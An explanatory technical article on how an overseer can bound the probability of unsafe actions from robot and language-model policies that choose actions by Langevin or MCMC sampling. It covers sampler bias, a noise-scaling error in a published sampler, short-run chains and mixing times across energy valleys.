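# Verifying the behaviour of policies that choose actions by Langevin or MCMC sampling

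## What is a policy defined by a sampler, and what must an overseer bound?

In machine learning, a policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action from what it observes, such as how to move a robot arm given a camera image. Most policies are neural networks that compute the action directly. A sampling policy instead uses a trained function that scores actions. At run time, a random procedure guided by the scores moves step by step through the possible actions and returns the one where it stops. This procedure is usually Langevin dynamics or another Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. Physicists and statisticians have used MCMC since the 1950s to draw samples from distributions they can't sample directly.

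An overseer has to judge whether such a policy is safe to run, and can't do this from the network alone, because the network only scores actions. For example, how often a robot swings its arm at head height depends on those scores, but also on where the sampler starts, how large its steps are, how much noise each step adds and when it stops. To verify the policy, the overseer must justify an upper bound on that frequency that accounts for all of these.

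### Scoring actions instead of computing them

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) contrasts explicit and implicit policies for robots that learn from demonstrations. An explicit policy is a function a = F(s) that maps an observation s to an action a. A common variant outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian (a bell curve) and draws the action from that. In any one situation, an overseer can easily check either version by running the network once and calculating the action, or the probability of a range of actions, from its output. An implicit policy uses a network E(s,a) that takes the observation and a candidate action together and returns one number, the energy. Actions with lower energy should be more likely. The network doesn't output an action, so a separate procedure has to find one.

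Energy functions are attractive because they can represent several good answers at once. Suppose demonstrators steer round an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error will output the average, straight ahead. An energy function can be low on both sides and high in the middle. Low energy means high probability, and each region of high probability separated from the others by regions of low probability is called a mode. Energy functions also handle abrupt switches well. Florence and colleagues tested this with a simulated particle that had to change goals suddenly. With 2,000 demonstrations, implicit policies reached 95% success in up to 16 dimensions, while explicit policies did so only in up to 8.

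Energies become probabilities through the formula

p(a|s) = exp(−E(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = ∫ exp(−E(s,a)) da.

This p is the target distribution, and the normalising constant Z(s) makes its probabilities add up to one. Comparing the probabilities of two actions takes little compute, because Z cancels from their ratio, which then depends only on the difference in their energies. But computing the probability of a set of actions requires Z, an integral over every action the robot could take. In one task from *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, two arms scoop up particles using a 12-dimensional action. Computing Z on a grid of 100 points per dimension would take 10^24 evaluations of the network for a single observation.

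The overseer also cannot rely on energies alone, because a region's probability depends on its volume too. Suppose every action in a dangerous region has an energy 10 units above every action in a safe one, which makes each dangerous action about 22,000 times less likely than a safe one. If the dangerous region is 2.6 times as wide in each of 12 dimensions, it has about 95,000 times the volume, and if these are the only two regions, it gets 81% of the probability.

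### Walking to an action

A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which each state depends only on the one before it and on fresh randomness. Here the states are candidate actions, and the observation stays fixed while the chain runs. A distribution is stationary if, when the current state is drawn from it, the next state has the same distribution. In MCMC, we construct a chain whose stationary distribution is p, run it until the starting state no longer matters, and keep the last state.

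Langevin dynamics does this with the slope of the energy. One Langevin step is

a_new = a − (h/2) ∇E(s,a) + √h · z,

where ∇E is the gradient with respect to the action (the direction in which energy rises fastest), h is the step size and z is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term pushes the action downhill. The noise keeps it from settling at the bottom, and the relative size of the two terms matters: with less noise the chain would crowd into the lowest points, with more it would spread out too far. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, wrote a separate symbol, q, for the distribution that K such steps produce. They noted that q approaches p as K goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. No working robot meets either condition.

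With a fixed step size the chain's jumps are slightly too crude, and its stationary distribution is not quite p. The Metropolis correction removes this error. It treats the Langevin step as a mere proposal. Write r(a′|a) for the density of proposing a′ from a. The chain then moves to a′ with probability

min{1, [p(a′|s) r(a|a′)] / [p(a|s) r(a′|a)]}

and otherwise stays where it is. Z cancels again, so the rule needs nothing beyond energies and gradients. It works by balance: under p, moves from a to a′ become exactly as frequent as moves from a′ to a, so p stays as it was. The correction costs extra computation and some rejected moves. The Langevin procedures of Du and Mordatch and of Florence and colleagues do without it.

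### Target, stationary distribution and output

A toy case shows how much these can differ. The action is one-dimensional with E(a) = a²/2, so p is a standard Gaussian, and any action above 2 counts as unsafe. The chain starts at a = 3 with step size h = 0.1. Each Langevin step multiplies the action by 0.95 and adds noise of variance 0.1, so the chain can be solved exactly.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Chance of an action above 2 |
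|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Stationary distribution of the chain | 0 | 1.03 | 2.4% |
| Output after 10 steps | 1.80 | 0.66 | 40% |
| Output after 100 steps | 0.02 | 1.03 | 2.5% |

The target p depends only on the learned energy. The stationary distribution depends on the chain as implemented, including its step size and any clipping or rescaling. The output distribution, q_K, is the distribution of the action the policy returns after K steps from its actual starting point, and the robot's actions are drawn only from this distribution. In the toy case, the step size causes almost no error, while stopping early causes a great deal. A Metropolis correction would make the stationary distribution equal to p, but it would barely reduce the error from stopping after ten steps.

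The toy case is also about as easy as such problems get, since it has one dimension and one mode. With several modes, the mixing time (the number of steps a chain needs to get close to its stationary distribution from any starting point) can be enormous.

### Who uses such policies

The current robot policies developed from implicit behavioural cloning, which was never purely a Langevin method. Florence and colleagues also searched for low-energy actions without gradients, including in their real-robot timing example. Their published Langevin formula differs from the correct one, as *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) points out, and with little noise it behaves as plain gradient descent.

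Boltzmann policies come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. A function Q(s,a) estimates the total reward expected from taking action a in state s, and the policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T), so −Q/T is the energy. The temperature T sets how strongly the policy favours the best-scoring actions. Sampling directly from this distribution is intractable when actions are continuous. *Sampling from Energy-based Policies using Diffusion* (Jain, Akhound-Sadegh and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) trains a second network to do the sampling, while *Langevin Policy for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers actions by running the discretised Langevin dynamics.

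Energy-based transformer policies use a transformer as the energy function. In *EBT-Policy*, Davies, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran one on a two-armed robot. The policy starts from Gaussian noise and descends the energy until the gradient is small or it reaches the step limit, which was 20 in their settings. They add Langevin noise to the steps during training but not when the robot acts.

Diffusion policies are the most widely used relatives of Langevin policies. A network is trained to remove noise from corrupted demonstrations, and at run time a chain of fixed length turns pure Gaussian noise into an action, typically in nearly 100 steps according to *STEP* (2026). *Diffusion Policy* (2023) describes this denoising as Langevin dynamics, with the network predicting the gradient of an energy. The comparison is a little loose because the gradient field changes with the noise level, so the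 chain has no single stationary distribution. An overseer can still compare the chain's output with the intended target. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the energy explicit and descends it in a fixed number of steps, adding no noise after the random start.

Robotics researchers are still developing methods that use learned energies. *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Ten times a second, the robot takes three gradient steps to adjust the goal it passes to its low-level controllers. Because the energy scores goals rather than actions and the steps add no noise, this method is better described as related to sampling policies than as an example of one. Two other papers add energies to vision-language-action models, which map images and instructions to movements. *EqC*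 (2026) uses the learned energy to refine the action iteratively, and *JevVLA* (2026) uses an energy to choose among a frozen policy's proposals and to steer continuous ones.

Language models can also be sampled this way, with a whole text as the "action". *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises a model's probability for each text to the fourth power, which favours texts that were already likely. The energy E is then −4 times the log-probability. At each step, the chain picks a random position in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or discards the rewrite by the Metropolis rule. It runs about ten such steps for each block of 192 tokens (word fragments). On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary low-temperature sampling.

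The gain doesn't appear in every test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method to another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The method scored 10.0% on the 2022–2024 problems, the same as standard sampling, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% across the AIME problems. Later papers have still varied the method. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs several chains that swap states. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) lowers the temperature as the chain runs, so the samples it draws during that process have no fixed target distribution.

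Some methods with "Langevin" in their name don't choose actions by Langevin sampling. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) adds Langevin noise to the weights of the networks that estimate future reward, and only while training them. An ordinary policy network then supplies the actions. No chain runs over actions, so the questions about where a chain starts and how many steps it takes don't arise at run time.

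### The bound the overseer needs

Call the actions that the overseer wants to be impossible or rare in a given situation the unsafe set B. It can change with the observation: reaching forward is fine until someone stands there. For a single decision, the overseer wants to establish that

q_K(B|s) ≤ ε

for some small ε and for every observation s that can come up. An average over observations won't do, since a policy can be harmless almost everywhere and reliably dangerous in one rare situation.

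If the bound ε holds at every decision in an episode, whatever happened before it, the chance of at least one unsafe action in T decisions is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is never more than Tε. The robot policy of Florence and colleagues acted five times a second, or 3,000 times in ten minutes. For that policy, an ε of one in ten thousand allows up to a 26% chance of an unsafe action every ten minutes. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the overseer needs an ε of about one in three million. If a policy saves time by starting each chain from its previous action, its past actions affect the next decision, so the bound must hold for every starting point that can occur.

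The classical way to get at q_K(B) goes through p. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set. Since B is one such set,

q_K(B|s) ≤ p(B|s) + TV(q_K, p).

In the toy case, the ten-step output is a distance of about 0.68 from the target, so the inequality allows a probability of up to 70% for a set whose true probability is 40%. The chain's stationary distribution is only about 0.006 from the target.

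The inequality separates the learned energy from the sampler. The first term, p(B|s), is small if training gave the unsafe actions little total probability, which depends on their volume as well as their energy. The second term, TV(q_K, p), measures the sampler's error. It is at most the distance from the output distribution q_K to the chain's stationary distribution, plus the distance from the stationary distribution to p. Running the chain for longer reduces the first distance. A smaller step size reduces the second but slows the chain, so with a fixed number of steps it tends to increase the first.

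The inequality gives a much weaker guarantee for rare events, because it adds the sampler's distance from its target to p(B|s). A distance of 0.01 would satisfy most statisticians, but it allows a 1% chance of an unsafe action at every decision, however small p(B|s) is. A limit of one in three million requires a distance below one in three million.

A policy can be safe even when its sampler's distribution is far from the target p. If a sampler omits the noise and always descends to the same safe action, its total variation distance from any continuous target is 1, the maximum, but its probability of an unsafe action is zero. An overseer who can directly bound that probability, q_K(B|s), doesn't need the sampler to match p.

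## Which distribution do the actions really come from?

Many of the samplers in published policies wouldn't draw from the target distribution p even if they ran forever. They take steps of finite size, often with noise on the wrong scale, and their code may clip large moves, tie the step size to the energy or stop as soon as the gradient is small. Most of them also run for few steps. Some of these choices make a particular unsafe action rarer than it is under p, and others make it more common, so an overseer who starts by analysing p, because it depends only on the trained network, can't cover them all with a single safety margin.

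### Finite steps widen the distribution

Suppose E(a) = a²/(2v), so that p is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. The gradient is a/v, and the Langevin step becomes

a_new = (1 − h/(2v)) a + √h · z.

The noise is independent of a, so the variances of the two terms add. Once the chain has settled, a_new has the same variance V as a, which means that

V = (1 − h/(2v))² V + h, and therefore V = v / (1 − h/(4v)).

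With v = 1 and h = 0.1 this gives 1.026, the slight excess in the toy case. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) gives the equivalent formula for any number of dimensions. The excess remains at a fixed step size however long the chain runs, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) stresses.

The chain's accuracy depends on the step size h relative to the target variance v. At h = 2v the chain has twice the correct variance, and from h = 4v upwards it never settles, because each gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands at least as far away on the other side. A peg-insertion task might allow a variance of only 0.01 in one direction, and a step size of 0.1 is too large for that. Chok (2026), in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, points out that a single step size has to suit the narrowest direction, which makes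 movement along the widest one slow.

Chok considers uncorrected samplers reasonable when the bias is small enough for the purpose, and advises comparing results across several small step sizes. The bias must be much smaller for estimating the probability of rare events than for estimating averages. In the toy case, actions above 5 have a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million under p. The chain's variance is only 2.6% too large, but this makes such actions 38% more likely.

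Some methods reduce this error with little extra computation. In the Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme, which Chok describes, each step uses the average of its new noise and the previous step's noise. This removes the variance error completely for a Gaussian target. More dimensions do not necessarily make the error worse. According to *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024), the step size may not need to be very small if the quantity of interest depends on only a few dimensions, as a limit on a gripper's height would.

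### A missing square root

In the sampler of Florence and colleagues, the noise term is h · z instead of √h · z. With their noise scale set to 1, the step is

a_new = a − (h/2) ∇E(s,a) + h · z.

This is the correct Langevin step with step size h² for the energy E/h. At h = 0.1, the chain therefore behaves as if every energy difference were ten times as large. Repeating the Gaussian calculation with noise of variance h² gives V = hv / (1 − h/(4v)), which is h times the previous result. For v = 1 and h = 0.1, the long-run distributions compare as follows.

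| Distribution | Variance | Chance of an action above 2 | Chance of an action between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 1 | 2.3% | 38% |
| Chain with noise √h · z | 1.03 | 2.4% | 38% |
| Chain with noise h · z | 0.10 | about 1 in 5 billion | 88% |

If the unsafe actions are the extreme ones, the error makes the policy far safer than p. But if training has wrongly given unsafe actions the lowest energies, the error can more than double their probability.

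In *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies*, Duy-Nguyen Ta and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute identified the error. They think it began as a transcription slip that confused the noise's variance, h, with its standard deviation, √h. They tested both versions by running each for 4,000 steps on a Gaussian and plotting the last 1,000. The correct version reproduced the mean and variance accurately, and the other did not.

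Ta and colleagues also found that the incorrect version seemed to work better in training. During training, the sampler produces "negative" actions, and the network learns to give the demonstrated action a lower energy than the negatives. On some tasks, they got good results only after reducing the noise scale to about 0.01, which kept the negatives very close to the demonstrated action. Taking the last state of each of many short chains also worked better than collecting samples from one long chain, although the long chain is the standard method in statistics.

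Ta and colleagues base their explanation on the loss function, InfoNCE. They argue that it rewards a strong statistical dependence between observations and actions, rather than approximating the likelihood of the demonstrations as Florence and colleagues had proposed. They also argue that its theory requires independent negatives. Negatives from separate short chains are closer to independent than those from one long chain. Negatives close to the demonstrated action also create deep, narrow valleys in the energy, which strengthens the dependence. Ta and colleagues still described the mismatch as a gap in understanding and hoped for a better theory.

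This argument also weakens the case for treating p as the intended behaviour. A network that perfectly minimises InfoNCE learns the ratio of how common an action is among demonstrations in a given situation to how common it is among the negatives. So exp(−E) matches the demonstrators' distribution only if the negatives are spread uniformly. With any other negatives, even a perfect sampler of p would act differently from the demonstrators.

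The settings that Florence and colleagues used on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot demonstrations, take the sampler further from p. Over 100 steps, the step size falls from 0.5 to 0.00001, with a noise scale of 0.5. If that scale is a standard deviation, the effective temperature falls from 0.125 to 0.0000025, whereas a correct sampler of p would keep it at 1. The chain begins as a random search and ends as plain gradient descent. It then runs another 100 steps at the smallest step size. If no component of the gradient exceeds 1, these extra steps hardly change the policy, because they shift the action by at most about 0.0005 in each dimension, on a scale from −1 to 1.

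A faithful sampler might even have made the robot perform worse. Training penalised gradient components above 1, and if the network stayed within that limit everywhere, its energy could vary by at most 2 across the range of any one action dimension. The best value in that dimension would then be at most 7.4 times as likely as the worst. For example, if the energy is |a|, the best action is 0, but p puts 38% of its probability on actions more than 0.5 away from 0. Weak noise keeps the sampled actions near low-energy values even when the energy function is this flat, which may be one reason the error did no obvious harm.

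Qi, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Towards Improving Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via MCMC Methods*, reuse the sampler's formula for a simulated robot that rolls dough, and state that its output converges to p. It doesn't converge to p with this noise term, but the policy still scored 0.65 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.48 for an explicit policy. Good task performance is therefore weak evidence that a sampler is correct.

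The error matters more when someone uses the samples to measure something. In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) used samples to decide which robots in a fleet needed human help. They trained two energy networks and estimated how much their target distributions differed, using the Jeffreys divergence. This measure is convenient because Z cancels, leaving only average energy differences, but the averages must be over samples from the two targets. For the details of the sampler, they refer to Florence and colleagues. Suppose the two networks agree on the best action, but one target has variance 1 and the other has variance 4. The true divergence is about 1.1, but samples drawn with the h · z noise term and h = 0.1 would give an estimate of 0.11.

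The estimate still correlated with the distance between the robot's action and an expert's, at 0.69 for two networks and 0.80 for five. This supports using it as a warning signal, whether or not it measures the divergence accurately.

### Clipping and variable step sizes

Clipping the gradient stops a chain from making very large moves, but it also changes the distribution the chain samples from. If the code caps the gradient and then adds normal noise, a one-dimensional chain with small steps samples from a new energy function whose slope never exceeds the cap. With a cap of 1 in the toy case, this energy rises more slowly at the extremes, so the chance of an action above 2 increases from 2.3% to 7.6%.

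Florence and colleagues instead cap the whole move, noise included, at 0.5. At the first step, if the gradient is 1, about one move in six hits the cap, and nearly all of those moves are downhill. Their gradient-free search also clips candidate actions to an allowed range. Clipping actions to a range concentrates probability on its boundary. In the toy case with a limit of 2, a Langevin chain at 1.9 has a 27% chance of landing exactly on 2 at its next step, whereas under p the probability of any single value is zero. This matters if the largest permitted action is also the most dangerous.

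Making the step size depend on the action has a subtler effect. Suppose the step size is h · c(a), and the noise correctly has variance h · c(a) as well. For small h, the chain settles to a density proportional to

exp(−E(a)) / c(a).

The chain moves quickly through regions where its steps are large, so it spends less time there. If c(a) = exp(E(a)), the steps grow with the energy and the chain samples actions with density proportional to exp(−2E(a)). In the toy case, this halves the variance and cuts the chance of an action above 2 to 0.23%.

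There are known ways to correct the sampled distribution when the step size varies. *Adaptive stepsize algorithms for Langevin dynamics* (2024) studies a correction term that restores the target, which in this notation adds (h/2)∇c to each step. When c = exp(E), this term exactly cancels the downhill term, leaving only noise that is stronger where the energy is higher. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes SamAdams, which bases the step size on a running average of the squared gradient and treats the varying step size as a rescaling of time that preserves the target. In physics, *The XY model at finite chemical potential using complex Langevin dynamics* (2010) weights each state by its step size when computing averages. A policy can't use this last method directly, because a robot carries out one action at a time and has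 no average to reweight.

### Energies trained on short chains

In the toy case, more steps would reduce the error caused by stopping early, but when training itself relies on short chains, more steps can make the output worse. Researchers at UCLA showed this in 2019 with energy-based models of images.

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2020), Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues trained networks using 100 Langevin steps from random noise. After 100 steps, the samples looked like realistic flowers or faces, but when the chains ran much longer, the images became oversaturated and their energies fell well below those of real photographs. The long runs for flowers included a Metropolis correction, so finite step size can't explain the result. The learned distribution p itself favoured unrealistic images. The team found the same defect in every earlier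 model of this type that they examined.

This happens because training compares the sampler's images with real ones and adjusts the energy until their average energies match. The network can achieve this by making the energy's slopes just steep enough for 100 steps to turn noise into a realistic image. Training doesn't constrain what happens after step 100. Giving the chain more steps during training doesn't help by itself, because the network learns gentler slopes and the chain covers about the same distance. In two-dimensional tests, the short-run samples matched the true distribution, while p itself concentrated on much narrower regions.

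Nijkamp and colleagues also trained energies whose long-run samples stay realistic. This required carefully tuned noise and far more sampling, about 20,000 steps per training update when chains started from noise, or 500 when each chain resumed from a stored earlier state. This is harder for a robot policy, which has a different target for every observation and can't share stored chains between observations. Ta and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by learning observations and actions jointly. Their model fitted the training data after a few passes but generalised very poorly.

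A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), reached the opposite conclusion and proposed keeping the short-run chain and discarding p. It calls the chain "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but argues that it is a valid model in its own right. When training converges, certain averages under q_K equal the same averages over the real data, while those under p generally don't. In the simplest case, the energy is a weighted sum of image features, and the averages are those of the features.

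Their results support this view of the chain as a generator. As K rose from 5 to 100, with a new network trained for each value, a standard measure of how far the samples are from real images fell from 213 to 64. The average slope of the energy fell from 7.8 to 0.5, so the total distance the chain could travel stayed roughly constant. The output also depended strongly on the starting noise, which it wouldn't if the chain had converged. Gradually changing that noise turned one face smoothly into another.

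This argument justifies an overseer studying q_K directly, but it doesn't show that q_K is safe. The distribution can match the averages that training compares and still produce rare, bad actions. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, it barely affects those averages.

### What EBT-Policy samples from

EBT-Policy, the energy-based transformer of Davies and colleagues, combines most of these features. In training, each chain runs for six steps plus a random number of extra steps, up to three. Before each step, the code normalises the candidate action and adds noise, whose standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.002 over the run. It then moves the candidate downhill by α∇E, where α = η · exp(E) and η has a base value of 1,000. The code also randomises η during training.

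This differs greatly from Langevin sampling of p, which would need noise with variance 2α at each step. Where the energy is close to zero, the standard deviation would be about 45, more than 200 times the largest value that EBT-Policy uses. Davies and colleagues write that regions of high energy receive stronger noise, but the noise level in their formula depends only on the step number.

The loss function is also a problem, because it adds up the squared distance between the candidate and the demonstrated action after every step. The random start carries no information about which demonstration the network should match, so the output that minimises this loss is the average demonstration for that observation, whatever the start. In the earlier obstacle example, even a perfectly trained network of unlimited flexibility would go straight ahead. Real training may stop well short of this minimum,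 and Davies and colleagues add randomness partly to help the policy find several modes. They acknowledge that Diffusion Policy still handles highly multimodal actions better.

Since EBT-Policy adds no noise to its steps when the robot acts, its procedure for a given observation is a fixed function F that turns a starting vector x into an action. Its output distribution is

q(B|s) = probability that F(s, x) lies in B, when x is standard Gaussian noise.

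The distribution of the actions depends on how many starting points lead to each valley of the energy, and much less on how deep the valley is. Suppose a safe valley and an unsafe valley have the same shape, but the unsafe one is 3 units higher. Under p, the unsafe valley has a probability of about 5%. If half of the starting points lead to it, the policy chooses an unsafe action half the time. With correct noise and enough time, the chain could escape to the lower valley, though this can be very slow.

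The normalisation also affects F. It resets the candidate's size before each gradient step, so only the direction of the starting vector matters. The last gradient step comes after the last normalisation, so the returned action can still differ from the normalised size.

Stopping once the gradient is small makes the number of steps part of F as well. This rule changes the output even when the chain is correct. If a chain in the toy case had already reached p, but returned the first action whose slope was below 0.5 in magnitude, every returned action would lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where p puts only 38% of its probability. The gradient can also be small on a high plateau or at a pass between two valleys, so stopping doesn't prove that the action has low energy. With α near 1,000, even a gradient of length 0.001 moves the action by a distance of 1.

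EBT-Policy still works well. It folded a towel in 86% of real-world trials, against 10% for Diffusion Policy, and in simulation it hung up a tool in 68% of trials, against 44%. These success rates are evidence about F on the tasks that Davies and colleagues ran, but they provide little evidence about p because the policy never samples from it.

More recent methods differ in how much they rely on a chain. *JevVLA* limits how much its energy gradient can correct a frozen policy's actions. When it only chooses among the frozen policy's proposals, an action that was never proposed can't be chosen, however low its energy. *ESP* (2026) uses no chain and turns an observation and random noise into an action with a single network evaluation. It replaces squared error with the energy score, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the output distribution equals the demonstrators' distribution.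 Despite its name, this score doesn't involve a learned energy function. Such a policy has no p to confuse with its output distribution, and no step size or chain length to set.

### The same weights can give different policies

For policies that do run a chain, the sampler's settings are as much a part of the policy as the network's weights. In the toy case, the chain starts at 3 and takes ten steps of size 0.1. Each row below changes one setting to show how much it matters. In every row, the energy function is the same and actions above 2 have a probability of 2.3% under p.

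| Change | Chance that the policy returns an action above 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 20 steps instead of 10 | 16% |
| Step size 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 16% |
| Start at 0 instead of 3 | 0.7% |
| Noise h · z instead of √h · z | 21% |

Developers routinely change sampler settings after training, often to save time. Davies and colleagues report 100% success in simulation with only two steps, from a policy trained with at least six. Ta and colleagues trained with a noise scale of 0.1 and then used 0.01 to choose actions. Each change alters the output distribution, though the weights stay the same. A test result or proven bound for the old settings doesn't carry over to the new ones unless the argument behind it covers both.

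## How long must a chain run before it matches its target?

A sampler with correct noise and a small step size approaches its target p if it runs for long enough. How long that takes depends mainly on the shape of the energy. If the energy has a single valley, a few hundred steps can be enough even in a dozen dimensions. If it has two valleys separated by a high ridge, the same sampler can need hundreds of thousands of steps even in one dimension. A policy that stops after 100 steps then ends up in a valley determined largely by where it started.

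### Measuring how fast a chain forgets

If π is the chain's stationary distribution, the mixing time is

t_mix(ε) = the smallest K for which TV(q_K, π) ≤ ε from every start.

When actions are unbounded, no single number of steps is enough for every start. In the Gaussian toy case, each step shrinks the distance from the centre by 5%, so a start 1,000 times as far away needs about 135 extra steps. Roberts and Rosenthal (2016), in *Complexity Bounds for Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms via Diffusion Limits*, avoid this problem by averaging over starts drawn from π. The overseer of a real policy can instead count steps from the starts that the code produces.

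The spectral gap measures how fast the chain forgets its start. Take any quantity f that depends on the action, such as the height of a gripper, and let Pf(a) be its expected value one step after a. For a chain that forgets everything at once, this expectation would be the same for every a. The gap γ is the share of the variation that is sure to vanish in one step:

γ = 1 − max over f of SD(Pf) / SD(f),

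where SD is the standard deviation over actions drawn from π. The gap bounds the distance after K steps:

TV(q_K, π) ≤ ½ (1 − γ)^K √χ², where χ² = ∫ q_0(a)² / π(a) da − 1.

The quantity χ² is large when the starting distribution q_0 fits π badly. With γ = 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of ten about every 230 steps.

For a Langevin chain with small steps, the gap follows from the shape of p. The target satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant ρ if, for every smooth f,

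Var_p(f) ≤ (1/ρ) · E_p[|∇f|²].

In words, f can vary a lot across p only if it is steep somewhere p puts a fair amount of probability. The gap is then about ρh/2 per step. A Gaussian with variance v has ρ = 1/v, which agrees with the factor 1 − h/(2v) by which each step shrinks the action.

A log-Sobolev inequality is a stronger condition of the same kind. It uses the relative entropy KL(q‖p) = ∫ q log(q/p) da, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when q equals p. The target satisfies the inequality with constant α if, for every smooth density q,

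KL(q‖p) ≤ (1/(2α)) · ∫ q |∇ log(q/p)|² da.

*Poincaré and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities by decomposition of the energy landscape* (Menz and Schlichting, 2012) explains that a log-Sobolev inequality implies a Poincaré inequality with the same constant. The log-Sobolev inequality also makes the KL divergence from the target fall like exp(−αhK) over K small steps of size h, where α is the log-Sobolev constant. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The log-Sobolev inequality helps most when the chain starts far from its target, because the number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of the initial KL. Under a Poincaré inequality it grows with the logarithm of the initial χ² divergence, and χ² can be exponential in the dimension.

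### Energies with one valley

If the energy curves upwards by at least α in every direction, everywhere, then p satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α. Suppose the curvature also never exceeds L, and the action has d dimensions. For step sizes up to α/(2L²), *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* proves that

KL(q_K‖p) ≤ exp(−αhK/2) · KL(q_0‖p) + 4hdL²/α.

The first term is the error left over from the starting distribution, and the second bounds the bias from the step size. Reaching a relative entropy of δ takes on the order of (L/α)² · d/δ steps, times a logarithmic factor. The number of steps grows linearly with the dimension d, which is more favourable than what follows.

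The theorem's constants can make its bound loose. For a 12-dimensional standard Gaussian and a start with relative entropy 1, the theorem needs about 8.8 million steps to guarantee a total variation distance of 0.01. Solving this chain exactly shows that about 350 steps are enough with a well-chosen step size. The theorem holds for every energy with the same α and L, so a long proven time doesn't mean that a particular chain is slow.

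Other methods depend less on dimension. According to *The query complexity of sampling from strongly log-concave distributions in one dimension* (2021), Metropolis-corrected Langevin needs a number of steps proportional to √d over this class of energies. Roberts and Rosenthal obtain d^(1/3) when the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, compared with d for a random walk that ignores the gradient. Their result concerns how fast a single coordinate settles. *Query lower bounds for log-concave sampling* (2023) shows that no method can handle all such energies in a number of steps independent of dimension.

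Learned energies are rarely convex, but small departures from convexity do little harm. Adding a bump whose values span a range of b to a convex energy reduces the log-Sobolev constant by a factor of at most exp(b). This bound is 2.7 for b = 1 and 22,000 for b = 10, and a ridge of height 10 between two valleys can slow a chain by roughly that much.

### Two valleys and a ridge

The following energy will serve as a running example:

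E(a) = 10(a² − 1)² + 1.5a, with unsafe set B: a > 0.

The energy function E has a safe valley at a = −1.02, with energy −1.51, and an unsafe valley at a = 0.98, with energy 1.49. The ridge between them is at a = 0.04 and has energy 10.03. Integrating exp(−E) numerically gives p(B) = 5.0%.

The policy draws its starting point uniformly from [−2, 2] and takes 100 Langevin steps with h = 0.01. At this step size, a chain almost always moves down into the valley on the side of the ridge where it started. About 49% of chains start on the unsafe side. Noise carries some chains that start near the ridge across it, but about as many cross in each direction. The policy therefore returns an unsafe action about 49% of the time, roughly ten times the probability of an unsafe action under p.

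The error disappears only when chains climb back over the ridge. The Eyring–Kramers formula, from the theory of chemical reactions, estimates how long this takes. Chemists and physicists used it from the 1930s and 1940s, but according to Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, a full proof in several dimensions came only in 2004. For a one-dimensional Langevin chain with small steps, it reads

expected steps ≈ (4π/h) / √(E″(x) |E″(z)|) · exp(E(z) − E(x)),

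where x is the bottom of the valley, z is the top of the ridge and E″ is the curvature. Here the curvatures are 75.4 and −39.8 and the climb is 8.54, which gives about 118,000 steps. In one dimension Berglund also gives an exact integral for the continuous process, and evaluating it numerically gives 123,000. Both figures ignore the step-size bias, which at h = 0.01 makes the variance within each valley about a quarter too large, so "on the order of 100,000" is a fair summary. Climbing out of the deeper, safe valley takes about 2.3 million steps.

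With these two rates, the unsafe share after K steps is approximately 5% + 44% · exp(−K/117,000).

| Steps | Chance of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 24% |
| 500,000 | 5.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% |

A policy that acts five times a second would need 2.5 million gradient evaluations a second to reach even the fourth row.

Berglund cites a proof that the waiting time approaches an exponential distribution as the noise gets weaker relative to the ridge, so it is close to memoryless. A chain that has spent 50,000 steps in the unsafe valley is no nearer to leaving than when it arrived. Its samples still look settled, because it explores the valley itself within a few dozen steps. Menz and Schlichting prove that this gap between fast exploration and slow crossing is general when ridges are high. The Poincaré constant stays good within a valley, and the crossings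 determine the constant for the whole landscape. In the running example, the constant is roughly 75 inside the unsafe valley and 0.0017 overall. The overall constant is so small because a function equal to 0 on the safe side and 1 on the unsafe side varies a good deal under p, but its whole slope can lie on the ridge, where p has almost no probability.

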